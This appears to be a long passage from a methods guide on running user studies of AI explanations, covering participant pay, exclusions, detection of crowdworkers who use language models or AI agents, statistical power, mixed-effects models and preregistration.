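*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowdworkers, published up to November 2023. Of these, 83 reported a base payment, 52 a bonus and 47 both. Eight did not mention incentives. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected their results, and five discussed how the researchers had explained the scheme to participants. More researchers probably explained the scheme but did not report doing so.

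Researchers rarely gave reasons for the amounts they paid, and their pay schemes varied widely. One scheme paid everyone $2.50, another paid $5 extra for more than 65% accuracy, and another paid 5 cents for a correct answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. In one study, the researchers picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct. Results on the effect of stakes also differed. One study found that the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model, at least over the small range it tested.

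Kaur and colleagues propose a framework with five steps:

1. State what the pay is for, such as fair compensation, careful reading or imitating the stakes of the real job.
2. Set a base payment from the expected time, the difficulty, the minimum wage and a pilot study.
3. Decide whether to add a bonus, how large it should be, what behaviour earns it and how performance converts into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
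5. Consider how the pay may have affected the results.

The paper applies the framework to an earlier study of trip planning, which paid £8 an hour plus 20p per correct answer. It considers a larger bonus for correct answers when the AI was wrong, but rejects the idea because the study aimed to measure how people naturally rely on AI. The framework makes choices like this explicit, but it doesn't tell researchers how much to pay. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow it produce better data.

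Participants must understand how they will be paid before they start. One study in the review included a question about the reward in its comprehension test. In a study with penalties, researchers could ask what a participant would earn for eight correct answers and two wrong ones.

### Comprehension tests, attention checks and exclusions

A comprehension test checks whether participants understand the task, the explanation or the pay. An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will answer correctly, such as an instruction to select "strongly disagree". Someone can pass an attention check and still misread a heatmap, so one can't replace the other. An exclusion rule states which participants' data the researchers will leave out, such as data from anyone who fails two attention checks.

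Exclusions made before participants join a condition change who the results apply to, but the comparison between conditions remains fair. Exclusions made afterwards can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose each of two groups has 80 careful people, who get 75% of cases right, and 20 careless people, who get 50%. Both groups average 70%, and the explanation has no effect. The researchers then test the explanation group on how to read the heatmap and exclude 15 of its careless members. The control group has no heatmap, so it takes no test. The explanation group's average rises to

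(80 × 75% + 5 × 50%) ÷ 85 = 73.5%,

and the explanation appears to add 3.5 points.

Holstein and colleagues assigned participants to a pay scheme, then excluded anyone who twice failed a test about the bonus. The targeted bonus has more complicated rules than the plain payment, so the test could have removed different kinds of people from each group. Sixt and colleagues' uneven exclusions in the experiment with invented animals raise the same concern.

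An exclusion rule can bias the comparison between conditions even when it is the same for all of them. If researchers exclude everyone who spends less than ten seconds on a case, they will remove fewer careless people from the explanation group, because explanations take time to read. A rule can also remove the behaviour under study. Excluding people who never disagree with the model would remove the worst cases of overreliance, and if explanations lead more people to behave this way, the rule would hide that harm.

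The safest approach is to test attention and general understanding before random assignment. If participants need training in a particular explanation, researchers can give the control group an equally difficult lesson and test on another topic. They should then analyse all assigned participants, whether or not they passed later checks, and also report the result with exclusions. The factory workers' gain in the circuit-board experiment is more convincing because it was similar with and without exclusions.

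Including participants who fail attention checks can hide a real effect, because careless answers add noise. But some users of the finished tool will be careless too, so a company that wants to know how explanations will affect all its staff needs the result for all participants. A researcher studying what attentive readers can learn has more reason to focus on those who pass.

### Participants who use language models

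Researchers who use attention checks assume that a careless participant will give careless answers. That was reasonable before people could hand the questions to a language model. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, but that language models can follow complex instructions.

A participant may use a language model for help with some answers or have an AI agent complete the whole study. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) studied the first kind of use by asking Mechanical Turk workers to summarise texts. Using keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. Summarising is easy to delegate, and they were unsure whether the figure would apply to other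 tasks. Clicking on one of two photographs leaves less to delegate than writing a paragraph about why a model made an error.

In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used language models despite being asked not to. In their own pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but many answers looked machine-written.

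In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood presented evidence that AI agents can complete a whole study. Westwood built an agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed the study's attention check and its tests for AI. The result did not show how many agents were completing surveys.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best current estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first ran 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the people failed them, and others because almost every agent passed. The five best tests flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent that worked without human help. When the researchers ran the survey on seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed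 at least one test was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, where they recruited through the company CloudResearch.

These figures only approximate the number of AI agents, because a person who looks up answers or pastes text might fail a test, while someone who occasionally asks a language model for help might pass every test. The samples were also small, with 100 people from Mechanical Turk and 200 from Prolific.

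A preprint funded by Prolific found less of a problem. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The lead author suspects that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots rather than chatbots, because the answers were poor and chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that outsiders can't check its detection tool.

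In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a false identity on a platform that monitors accounts over time. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is sound. Both sets of estimates suggest that platform choice makes a large difference and that Mechanical Turk is the riskiest platform tested.

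### What automated answers do to a comparison

Random assignment spreads automated respondents across the conditions, but it doesn't make them respond to explanations as people do. If a share *m* of the responses is automated, then

measured effect = (1 − *m*) × effect on people + *m* × effect on automated respondents.

Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 10 points and 20% of the responses are automated. If the explanation does nothing for the automated respondents, the study will measure an effect of 8 points. If it raises their accuracy by 20 points, the study will measure 12. Unlike researchers who simulate participants on purpose, those running the study may not know that any of their data came from a language model.

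Paying a bonus for accuracy gives participants a reason to read the explanation, but also to ask a language model for the answer. Researchers can reduce this temptation by choosing tasks where outside help is of little use, such as predicting the outputs of a model that exists only in the study.

### Countermeasures and their limits

The simplest steps are to ask participants not to use AI, explain why their own answers matter, and block copying and pasting. Rilla and colleagues report that these measures somewhat reduce the use of language models, though a determined participant can retype the text. Showing instructions as pictures or video makes copying harder, but many models can now read images.

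Researchers can also record how people type, or include instructions that software can read but people can't see. Typing records were the most effective single test in Zhang and colleagues' study. Hidden instructions may flag a blind participant who uses a screen reader, so failing that test alone is weak grounds for refusing payment. Combining tests catches more automated answers but also flags more real people, so Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms in person.

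Researchers will probably have to keep developing new tests as new agents pass the old ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one agent whose designer knew the tests in advance passed every test it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1. The high cost currently deters people from using agents like this, but it may fall, and a study with large bonuses offers more to gain.

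Supervised sessions, in person or by video, give the strongest assurance that a human is answering, but they cost much more and raise privacy concerns. One compromise is to run most of the study online without supervision and a smaller part with it, then compare the effect of the explanations in the two groups, although a small supervised group can reveal only a large discrepancy.

Removing suspected automated answers also excludes participants after assignment. Participants who see written explanations have more text to copy, so a detection test that counts copying may flag more of them than of the control group. Researchers can run detection tests before assignment, on a page that is the same for everyone, and report how many participants any later test flagged in each condition.

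## Sample size, power and repeated judgements

Even when every participant is human and attentive, one group will usually score a little higher than another by chance. Larger studies average out more of this variation. The number of responses a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect, and on how many people and items those responses come from.

### False positives, false negatives and power

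If an explanation has no effect, researchers who call a result significant when p < .05 have a 5% risk of a false positive, which is a significant result without a real effect. A false negative is a non-significant result when the explanation does have an effect. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a stated size, so it equals one minus the risk of a false negative. The usual target is 80%, which Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) describe in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* as a compromise between certainty and cost.

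Suppose people answer 70% of items correctly without an explanation, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75%. With *n* independent responses in each condition, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the observed difference) is

SE = √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *n*}.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

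*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,248.

The study needs about 1,248 independent responses per condition. Detecting a rise to 80% would take only about 290, and detecting a rise to 72.5% about 5,100, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample. Placebo comparisons therefore need large samples. If random highlighting produces two thirds of the gain, as in Lai and Tan's experiment, detecting the remaining third takes about nine times as many responses as detecting the whole gain.

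### Twenty answers from one person

Most studies ask each participant to judge many items, and answers from the same person are not independent. If someone gets the first ten items right, they are probably good at the task and likely to get the next one right too. Their later answers therefore add less information than answers from new people.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in responses that comes from differences between people. In the example, a *ρ* of 0.1 means that people's underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If each person gives *m* responses, the required number of responses grows by the *design effect*:

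design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If each participant gives 20 responses and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each condition then needs 1,248 × 2.9 ≈ 3,619 responses, or about 181 people. Researchers who treated the responses as independent would recruit 63 per condition.

| Responses per person | People per condition, *ρ* = 0.05 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181 | 238 | 350 |
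| 20 | 122 | 181 | 300 |
| 40 | 93 | 153 | 275 |
| 100 | 75 | 137 | 260 |

Extra responses from the same people soon add little power. With a *ρ* of 0.1, asking each person for 100 responses instead of 20 multiplies their work by five but reduces the number of people needed by only a quarter. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, found a similar pattern by simulating experiments from eight large sets of reaction times. For most of the 19 effects, testing many people with few trials each gave more power than testing few people with many trials each.

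Comparing an explanation's effect in two populations takes far more people than measuring it in one. To detect that an explanation helps experts by five points more than it helps crowdworkers, researchers need four groups of about 362 people each, because each of the two measured effects has its own chance error.

### Why more people cannot replace more items

Items vary, as participants do. An explanation may help a lot with one review and mislead readers of another. For researchers who want to draw conclusions about reviews in general, the reviews in a study are a sample, just as the participants are.

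Suppose the explanation raises accuracy by 5 points on average, but the effect varies between items with a standard deviation, *τ*, of 10 points. When both conditions use the same *q* items, the standard error becomes

SE = √(*V* ÷ *n* + *τ*² ÷ *q*),

where *n* is now the number of people per condition and *V* covers the variation between people and between their responses. Recruiting more people shrinks only *V* ÷ *n*. With 20 items, the standard error can never fall below 10 ÷ √20 ≈ 2.2 points, even with a million participants.

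| Items in the study | Power with 181 people per condition | Power with unlimited people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 61% |
| 40 | 55% | 89% |
| 100 | 69% | over 99% |

Each person still judges 20 items in every row, so the improvement down the table requires no extra responses. With 100 items, different people get different sets of 20, and each set appears in both conditions. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) recommends this approach when each participant cannot judge many items.

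Judd and colleagues think many researchers assume that enough participants will always give adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis in one field of psychology in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items (which they call "targets"). Studies of explanations can have equally few items. In Dinu and colleagues' Airbnb experiment, each group gave roughly 1,000 answers about the same ten listings.

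The problem is worse when each condition uses different items, because one condition can then get easier items by chance. Under Judd and colleagues' formula, a study with eight items in total and large differences between them would have only about 20% power to detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), even with unlimited participants.

Using more items cannot fully make up for having fewer people. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* reports simulations of studies that compare how two populations combine information from several senses. To detect a difference of 10%, the simulated studies needed 450 people with one stimulus, 300 with two and 205 with sixteen.

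Repeating a study with the same items and new people cannot show that the result applies to other items. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use new items, and often more of them. Researchers interested only in a fixed set of items, such as the questions in a particular exam, can ignore *τ*, but their conclusions apply only to that set.

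### What a within-subjects design saves

In a within-subjects version of the example, each person judges ten items with explanations and ten without. Someone who is good at the task scores higher on both halves, so their ability cancels out of the difference between the two scores. If the explanation helps everyone equally, the design effect falls to 1 − *ρ* = 0.9. The study then needs about 113 people in total instead of 362.

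The reduction in sample size is smaller if the explanation helps some people more than others. If its effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, the study needs about 144 participants. This is still a large reduction, but researchers must weigh it against the risk that participants carry habits from one condition into the other.

The design does not reduce *τ*² ÷ *q*. Each item should appear with an explanation for half the participants and without one for the other half, so that neither condition has easier items, but a study with 20 items still has *q* = 20 however the items are assigned.

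### A model with terms for people and items

A *mixed-effects model* estimates the effect of an explanation while allowing for differences between people and between items. For correct and incorrect answers, it can take this form:

log[*P*ᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − *P*ᵢⱼ)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ.

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that person *i* answers item *j* correctly, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the person sees an explanation and 0 if not. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

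- *β*₀ sets the accuracy of an average person on an average item without an explanation. For 70% accuracy, it is 0.85.
- *β*₁ is the average effect of the explanation, which the study is trying to estimate. A rise from 70% to 75% corresponds to 0.25.
- *u*ᵢ is how much better or worse than average person *i* is without explanations.
- *s*ᵢ is how much more or less than average the explanation helps person *i*.
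- *v*ⱼ is how easy or hard item *j* is without an explanation.
- *w*ⱼ is how much more or less than average the explanation helps on item *j*.

The model treats the last four terms as random draws and estimates how widely each varies. In a between-subjects study, each participant works in only one condition, so the data cannot separate *s*ᵢ from *u*ᵢ, and researchers leave *s*ᵢ out.

Leaving important terms out of a statistical model produces false positives. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, collected ratings of computer-written summaries, fitted a similar model, and used it to simulate studies in which all the summarisers were equally good but individual annotators preferred different ones. When three annotators rated everything, a t-test that treated the ratings as independent found a significant difference in about 40% of the studies instead of the expected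 5%. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%.

A common shortcut is to average each person's answers and run a t-test on the averages. This accounts for repeated answers from the same person, but it ignores differences between items, so it doesn't support conclusions about new items.

Models with this many terms sometimes fail to produce stable estimates. Judd and colleagues suggest dropping terms for complicated interactions that probably don't exist. Researchers should be reluctant to drop *w*ⱼ for that reason, because a study with few items may be unable to estimate it even when it is large.

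### A few experts and many cases

Studies with experts often have many cases but very few people. If an explanation's effect varies between experts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over three experts has a standard error of at least 10 ÷ √3 ≈ 5.8 points, however many cases they judge. The researchers must also estimate that standard deviation from three people, which widens the 95% confidence interval for experts in general to about 25 points on either side of the estimate. With twelve experts, the interval would extend about 6 points on either side.

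Three experts who judge hundreds of cases, like the three fraud analysts, can still provide good evidence about how those three would do on similar cases. For such a claim, the statistical model includes a fixed effect for each expert instead of treating the experts as a sample from a larger group.

Reporting each expert's result separately also helps. If the explanation made no difference, each expert would have about an even chance of scoring higher with it, so three out of three experts would do so about one time in eight. Five out of five would do so only about one time in 32, so that result would be reasonable evidence that the explanation helps at least some experts.

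*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of AI support for analysing sleep recordings, sought to support the broader claim. The researchers calculated an effect for each participant, then used a bootstrap: they drew 10,000 new samples of participants and took the confidence interval from the spread of the sample averages. This treats people rather than recordings as the sample, but it tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few participants.

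### Estimating power by simulation

Formulas like the ones above cover simple designs. For anything more complicated, researchers can invent data and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, set out a general procedure. For a study of explanations, it works like this:

1. Choose the statistical test, the number of people and the number of items.
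2. Choose values for the baseline accuracy, the effect of the explanation, and the variation between people and items.
3. Generate a random dataset from those values and run the test on it.
4. Repeat this many times. The power is the share of datasets with a significant effect in the right direction.

With 1,000 simulated repetitions, an estimate of 80% power is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) is a tutorial for mixed-effects models that covers how to choose the number of items.

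Simulation can show that a formula overestimates power. Brysbaert and Stevens used a dataset in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words and the effect was a difference of 16 milliseconds. According to a formula, 40 people would need about 96 words for 80% power. When the researchers drew random samples from the real data, 40 people and 100 words gave 70% power.

Power estimates depend heavily on the assumed values. *Internet-based language production research with overt articulation* describes a study planned to have 80% power with 36 participants. The plan used estimates from a laboratory study and assumed that the effect was the same for every item. Later simulations used the study's own data and allowed the effect to vary between items. They put the power at 60% to 72%, even with 96 participants. Several assumptions changed at once, so item variation may not explain the whole drop. The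 later figures also relied on the effect observed in the study, a practice Card and colleagues advise against.

### Choosing the effect to plan for

Many studies of explanations give no reason for their sample size, and those that do often rely on a conventional effect size. For example, *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of a system that corrects people's misreadings of explanations, used the power calculator G*Power with a "medium" effect of *f* = 0.25 and arrived at 53 people in each of six conditions. The study then analysed people's understanding with a mixed-effects model, although the effect size in the calculation did not distinguish variation between people from variation between items.

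With two groups, *f* = 0.25 means a difference of half a standard deviation. In the running example, people's scores on 20 items have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a medium effect is a gain of 8.5 points. Detecting it takes about 64 people per condition. If the real gain is 5 points, a study of that size has only 38% power.

The convention is also easy to misapply. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists sample sizes from 100 to 286 for its analyses and calls both *d* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.25 medium. With two groups, *f* = 0.25 corresponds to *d* = 0.5, which is twice the *d* that the paper calls medium.

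Standardised effects also depend on how many items each person judges. In Brysbaert and Stevens's data, the same 16-millisecond effect was *d* = 0.19 when they averaged each person's responses over 20 words and 0.87 over 420 words, because averaging over more words removed more noise. A published *d* is therefore a poor guide for a study with a different number of items.

It is better to plan for the smallest gain that would matter in practice, in percentage points or money, and use a pilot to estimate the variation. Researchers should also check that such a gain is possible. In the earlier example of sorting customer messages, even a perfect explanation could add only three points, so a study sized to detect a five-point gain would almost certainly find nothing.

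### When no significant difference is good news

A non-significant result does not show that an explanation is useless. In each of the three hypothetical studies in the table, people with explanations scored one point higher than people without them, but none of the differences is significant.

| People per condition | 95% confidence interval for the gain | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
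| 20 | −9.5 to 11.5 points | −7.8 to 9.8 points |
| 181 | −2.5 to 4.5 points | −1.9 to 3.9 points |
| 580 | −1.0 to 3.0 points | −0.6 to 2.6 points |

The results of the study with 20 people per condition are compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm, while those of the study with 580 indicate that a gain of more than about three points is unlikely.

An *equivalence test* makes this kind of conclusion precise. Researchers choose a margin, such as 3 points either way, within which they would treat the explanation's effect as negligible. They then test whether they can reject both a gain of 3 points or more and a loss of 3 points or more, each at the 5% level. They can reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. In the table, only the study with 580 people passes. With a margin of 5 points, the study with 181 would pass too.

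Showing that an effect is negligible usually takes more people than detecting a worthwhile one. If the explanation truly makes no difference, a study needs about 580 people per condition for an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 3 points in either direction. Researchers should set this margin before seeing the data, because a wide enough margin can make almost any result look like equivalence. A company that only wants to know whether explanations are worth paying for can skip the test for harm and test only whether the benefit is below the upper limit.

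The Bayesian counterpart uses a *region of practical equivalence*. Researchers calculate the probability that the effect lies inside this region, given the data and their prior assumptions, rather than running two tests.

Lukassen and colleagues used this method in their experiments on electricity forecasts, where language models were the judges. They treated any odds ratio between 0.84 and 1.20 as practically no effect, which at 40% accuracy means a change of about four percentage points either way. They concluded that there was no practical effect only if at least 95% of the probability lay within that range.

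In one experiment, judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. Some saw only the forecast and its input data, while others also saw SHAP scores, accuracy figures and a written explanation. The odds ratio for the second group relative to the first was 1.25 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.18), and only 34.8% of the probability lay inside the region of practical equivalence. The interval runs from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 19, so the result shows neither a benefit nor the absence of one.

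Comparing judges who had the same data with and without the written text isolates the text's effect. Accuracy was 39.2% with the text and 41.7% without it, and the interval for the difference runs from roughly 16 points worse with the text to 10 points better. Lukassen and colleagues correctly report detecting no gain in accuracy from the texts, but this experiment cannot rule out a useful gain.

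Having too few items can weaken a null result as much as having too few participants. Liedeker and colleagues compared computed measures with people's ratings, and calculated that they would have needed about 89 explanations per dataset, about three times as many as they had, to detect a combination of measures that explained 15% of the variation. Adding raters would not have made up for the shortage of explanations.

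### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the effects that studies do find. With 64 people per condition, the standard error in the running example is 3 points, so a gain has to reach 5.9 points to be significant. If the true gain is 5 points, every significant result overstates it, and the average significant estimate is about 8 points.

Overestimates of an effect mislead anyone who plans a study from them. A team that expected an 8-point gain would recruit about 71 people per condition to get 80% power, but its power to detect the smaller true gain would be about 42%. If journals mostly publish significant results, the average published effect will also be too high.

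When the true effect is tiny, a significant result may point in the wrong direction. If the explanation raised accuracy by only one point, the study with 64 people per condition would produce a significant result about 6% of the time, and about one in six of those results would wrongly indicate that the explanation lowered accuracy.

Card and colleagues examined these risks in language research, where people often rate texts from competing models. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item.

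They then simulated such experiments, using several large datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary. With the variation found in most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points required ten or more ratings per item.

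The evidence that published estimates in this field are inflated is less direct. If only significant results were published, smaller studies should report larger effects. Card and colleagues found a slight tendency in that direction, but chance could easily explain it (p = .32). They infer inflation mainly from the low power of the designs.

Card and colleagues recommended more raters per item, but Steen and Markert later showed that when comparing systems instead of scoring individual texts, a fixed number of ratings gives more power if each rater judges different texts. For a study of explanations, this favours spreading participants over many items rather than collecting many answers about a few.

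Practice has changed little. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for reporting experiments in which people judge a language system's output, asks researchers for a power calculation and cites Card and colleagues. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 recent language papers with human evaluations and found none that had used a power analysis to choose its sample size. Among the studies that reported their numbers of annotators and samples, the medians were three annotators and 170 samples.

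According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate generated text, the noise in human ratings means that automatic metrics may be more reliable than human studies that are too small. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) adds that even a perfect annotator would need many judgements to separate two systems of similar quality. A computed score can be very precise because calculating it for thousands of items takes little effort. For explanations, however, a larger sample would not fix the weak link between computed scores and how much people benefit.

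## Preregistration and reporting

A 5% risk of a false positive applies to a single test that researchers chose before seeing the data. Most studies of explanations involve many tests, and researchers often decide how to run them after seeing the data.

### How analysis choices multiply

Suppose researchers compare three explanation methods with a no-explanation control, use two datasets, and measure both accuracy and trust. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 tests. If none of the explanations has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is

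1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

Tests that share participants or a control group are not independent, which usually makes the chance somewhat lower than 46%, but still far above 5%.

Exclusion rules add more choices. The researchers could analyse everyone, only those who passed an attention check, or only those who spent at least ten seconds on each item. These three options bring the total to 36 possible analyses. The three versions of each test mostly use the same data, but a p-value of .07 under one rule can easily become .04 under another.

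P-hacking is trying different analyses until one is significant and then reporting only that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which repeatedly reanalysed its data to get striking findings about eating habits. Eighteen of its papers were retracted. Honest researchers can make the same mistake if they see the results before choosing the exclusion rule that seems most sensible.

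If researchers report every test, they can correct for the number of tests. The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even when the tests are not independent. For *m* tests, it works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ *m*, the next with 0.05 ÷ (*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all those after it are not significant.

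Suppose the four smallest of the 12 p-values are .001, .0044, .012 and .030. The first three thresholds are .0042, .0045 and .0050, so only the first two results are significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with .0042, so only the first result would be significant.

Hase and Bansal's simulation experiment had 20 comparisons, and the smallest p-value was .014. The Holm correction for multiple comparisons would require that p-value to be at most .05 ÷ 20 = .0025, so neither of their two significant results would remain significant.

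The correction reduces power, so detecting an effect at the .0042 level takes about 75% more participants than at the .05 level. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as secondary. But the correction works only if *m* includes every test the researchers tried, and readers usually see only the tests in the paper.

### What a preregistration must fix

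A preregistration is a time-stamped record of a study's plan that readers can compare with the paper. Researchers can file one on a public website such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF). On AsPredicted, they fill in a short form covering the hypothesis, outcomes, conditions, analyses, exclusions and sample size, and state whether any data already exist.

The plan has to be specific enough to rule out the alternatives. For a study of highlighted words in reviews, it might look like this:

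| Part of the plan | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Explanations will help | People who see the highlights will judge more reviews correctly than people who see only the model's answer |
| Outcome | Performance | Share of 20 reviews judged correctly |
| Analysis | Test for a difference between groups | Mixed-effects model with terms for people and reviews, two-sided test at the 5% level |
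| Exclusions | Remove careless participants | Test comprehension before assignment, then analyse everyone assigned |
| Sample size | At least 100 people | 181 people per condition, with no analysis until the last has finished |

A study of explanations should also register the trained model, the items and the settings of the explanation method. Otherwise, the researchers could replace items for which the explanations worked badly.

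Preregistration depends on the data not existing yet, which is a problem when a language model stands in for participants or scores their written answers. Researchers can run such a study in minutes, reword the instructions until the result looks good, and then register the final version. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the study together with a list of eligible future models, then run it on the first of those models released afterwards.

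They tested this on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. When a set of instructions and settings produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model about 73% of the time. In one task, however, a model guessing at random would have crossed their threshold for a false effect about 31% of the time, so chance alone would make a false effect disappear around 70% of the time. The result is good evidence that testing on a new model exposes lucky findings, but weaker evidence that it exposes instructions that push every model towards the same answer.

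### Registered reports and deviations

An ordinary preregistration needs no approval, but in a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before data collection, and the journal normally agrees to publish the results however they turn out. Some writers use "preregistration" for both. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes this ambiguity, and its arguments concern registered reports.

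Review before data collection is especially useful for studies of explanations, because a reviewer who notices that a no-explanation control is missing can still ask for one. According to Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, more than 300 journals accepted registered reports, but none specialised in human-computer interaction (HCI).

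Researchers can depart from a preregistered plan if they disclose the change. In a checklist reproduced in *What is a Musical Scale?* (2026), PCI Psychology asks authors whether they distinguish the preregistered parts from the rest, report every planned analysis and disclose every deviation. In a useful disclosure, researchers also state whether they had seen the results when they made the change, and report the result of the original analysis where possible.

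Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues deviated from their own analysis plan. They had intended to use a standard test for comparing two percentages, but that test is unreliable when the percentages are close to 0% or 100%, as several of theirs were. They switched to a method that handles such cases and explained the change in a supplement.

### An experiment whose predictions failed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments on whether simple and transparent models help people. In total, 3,800 crowdworkers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

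The first experiment had 1,250 participants and varied two factors. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and it was either *clear*, showing the weight of each feature, or a *black box*. A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two-feature and eight-feature models to give the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so any difference between the groups should come from how the model was presented.

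After practising on ten apartments, participants judged 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model priced them much too high. One had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom.

The researchers registered three hypotheses:

- People will predict the outputs of the clear two-feature model best.
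- On ordinary apartments, people will follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black-box eight-feature model.
- The groups will differ in how well they correct the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments.

| | Clear, 2 features | Clear, 8 features | Black box, 2 features | Black box, 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 248 | 247 | 247 | 256 |
| Average error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
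| Average gap between own estimate and the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| Average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment | $1.48m | $1.38m | $1.36m | $1.25m |

The first hypothesis held (p < .001). Transparency helped only when the model had few features, since people shown the clear eight-feature model made the largest errors.

The experiment did not support the second hypothesis (p = .5). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly $8,000 closer to the model to $16,000 further away. Because the average price was $1.2 million, any benefit the experiment missed was probably small.

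On the three-bathroom apartment, people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated price than people with black boxes (p = .003), which is not what the researchers say they had expected. On the other unusual apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's prediction.

### Following up the surprise

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical US levels. This time the researchers preregistered the prediction that clear models would make people worse at correcting mistakes. The prediction held for the three-bathroom apartment (p < .001) but not clearly for the other apartment (p = .069). The results for the first two hypotheses were the same as in the first experiment.

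In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the model's prediction as a share of the original gap:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way toward the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.25. On ordinary apartments, people again followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the black-box eight-feature model, but clear models no longer made people worse at correcting mistakes.

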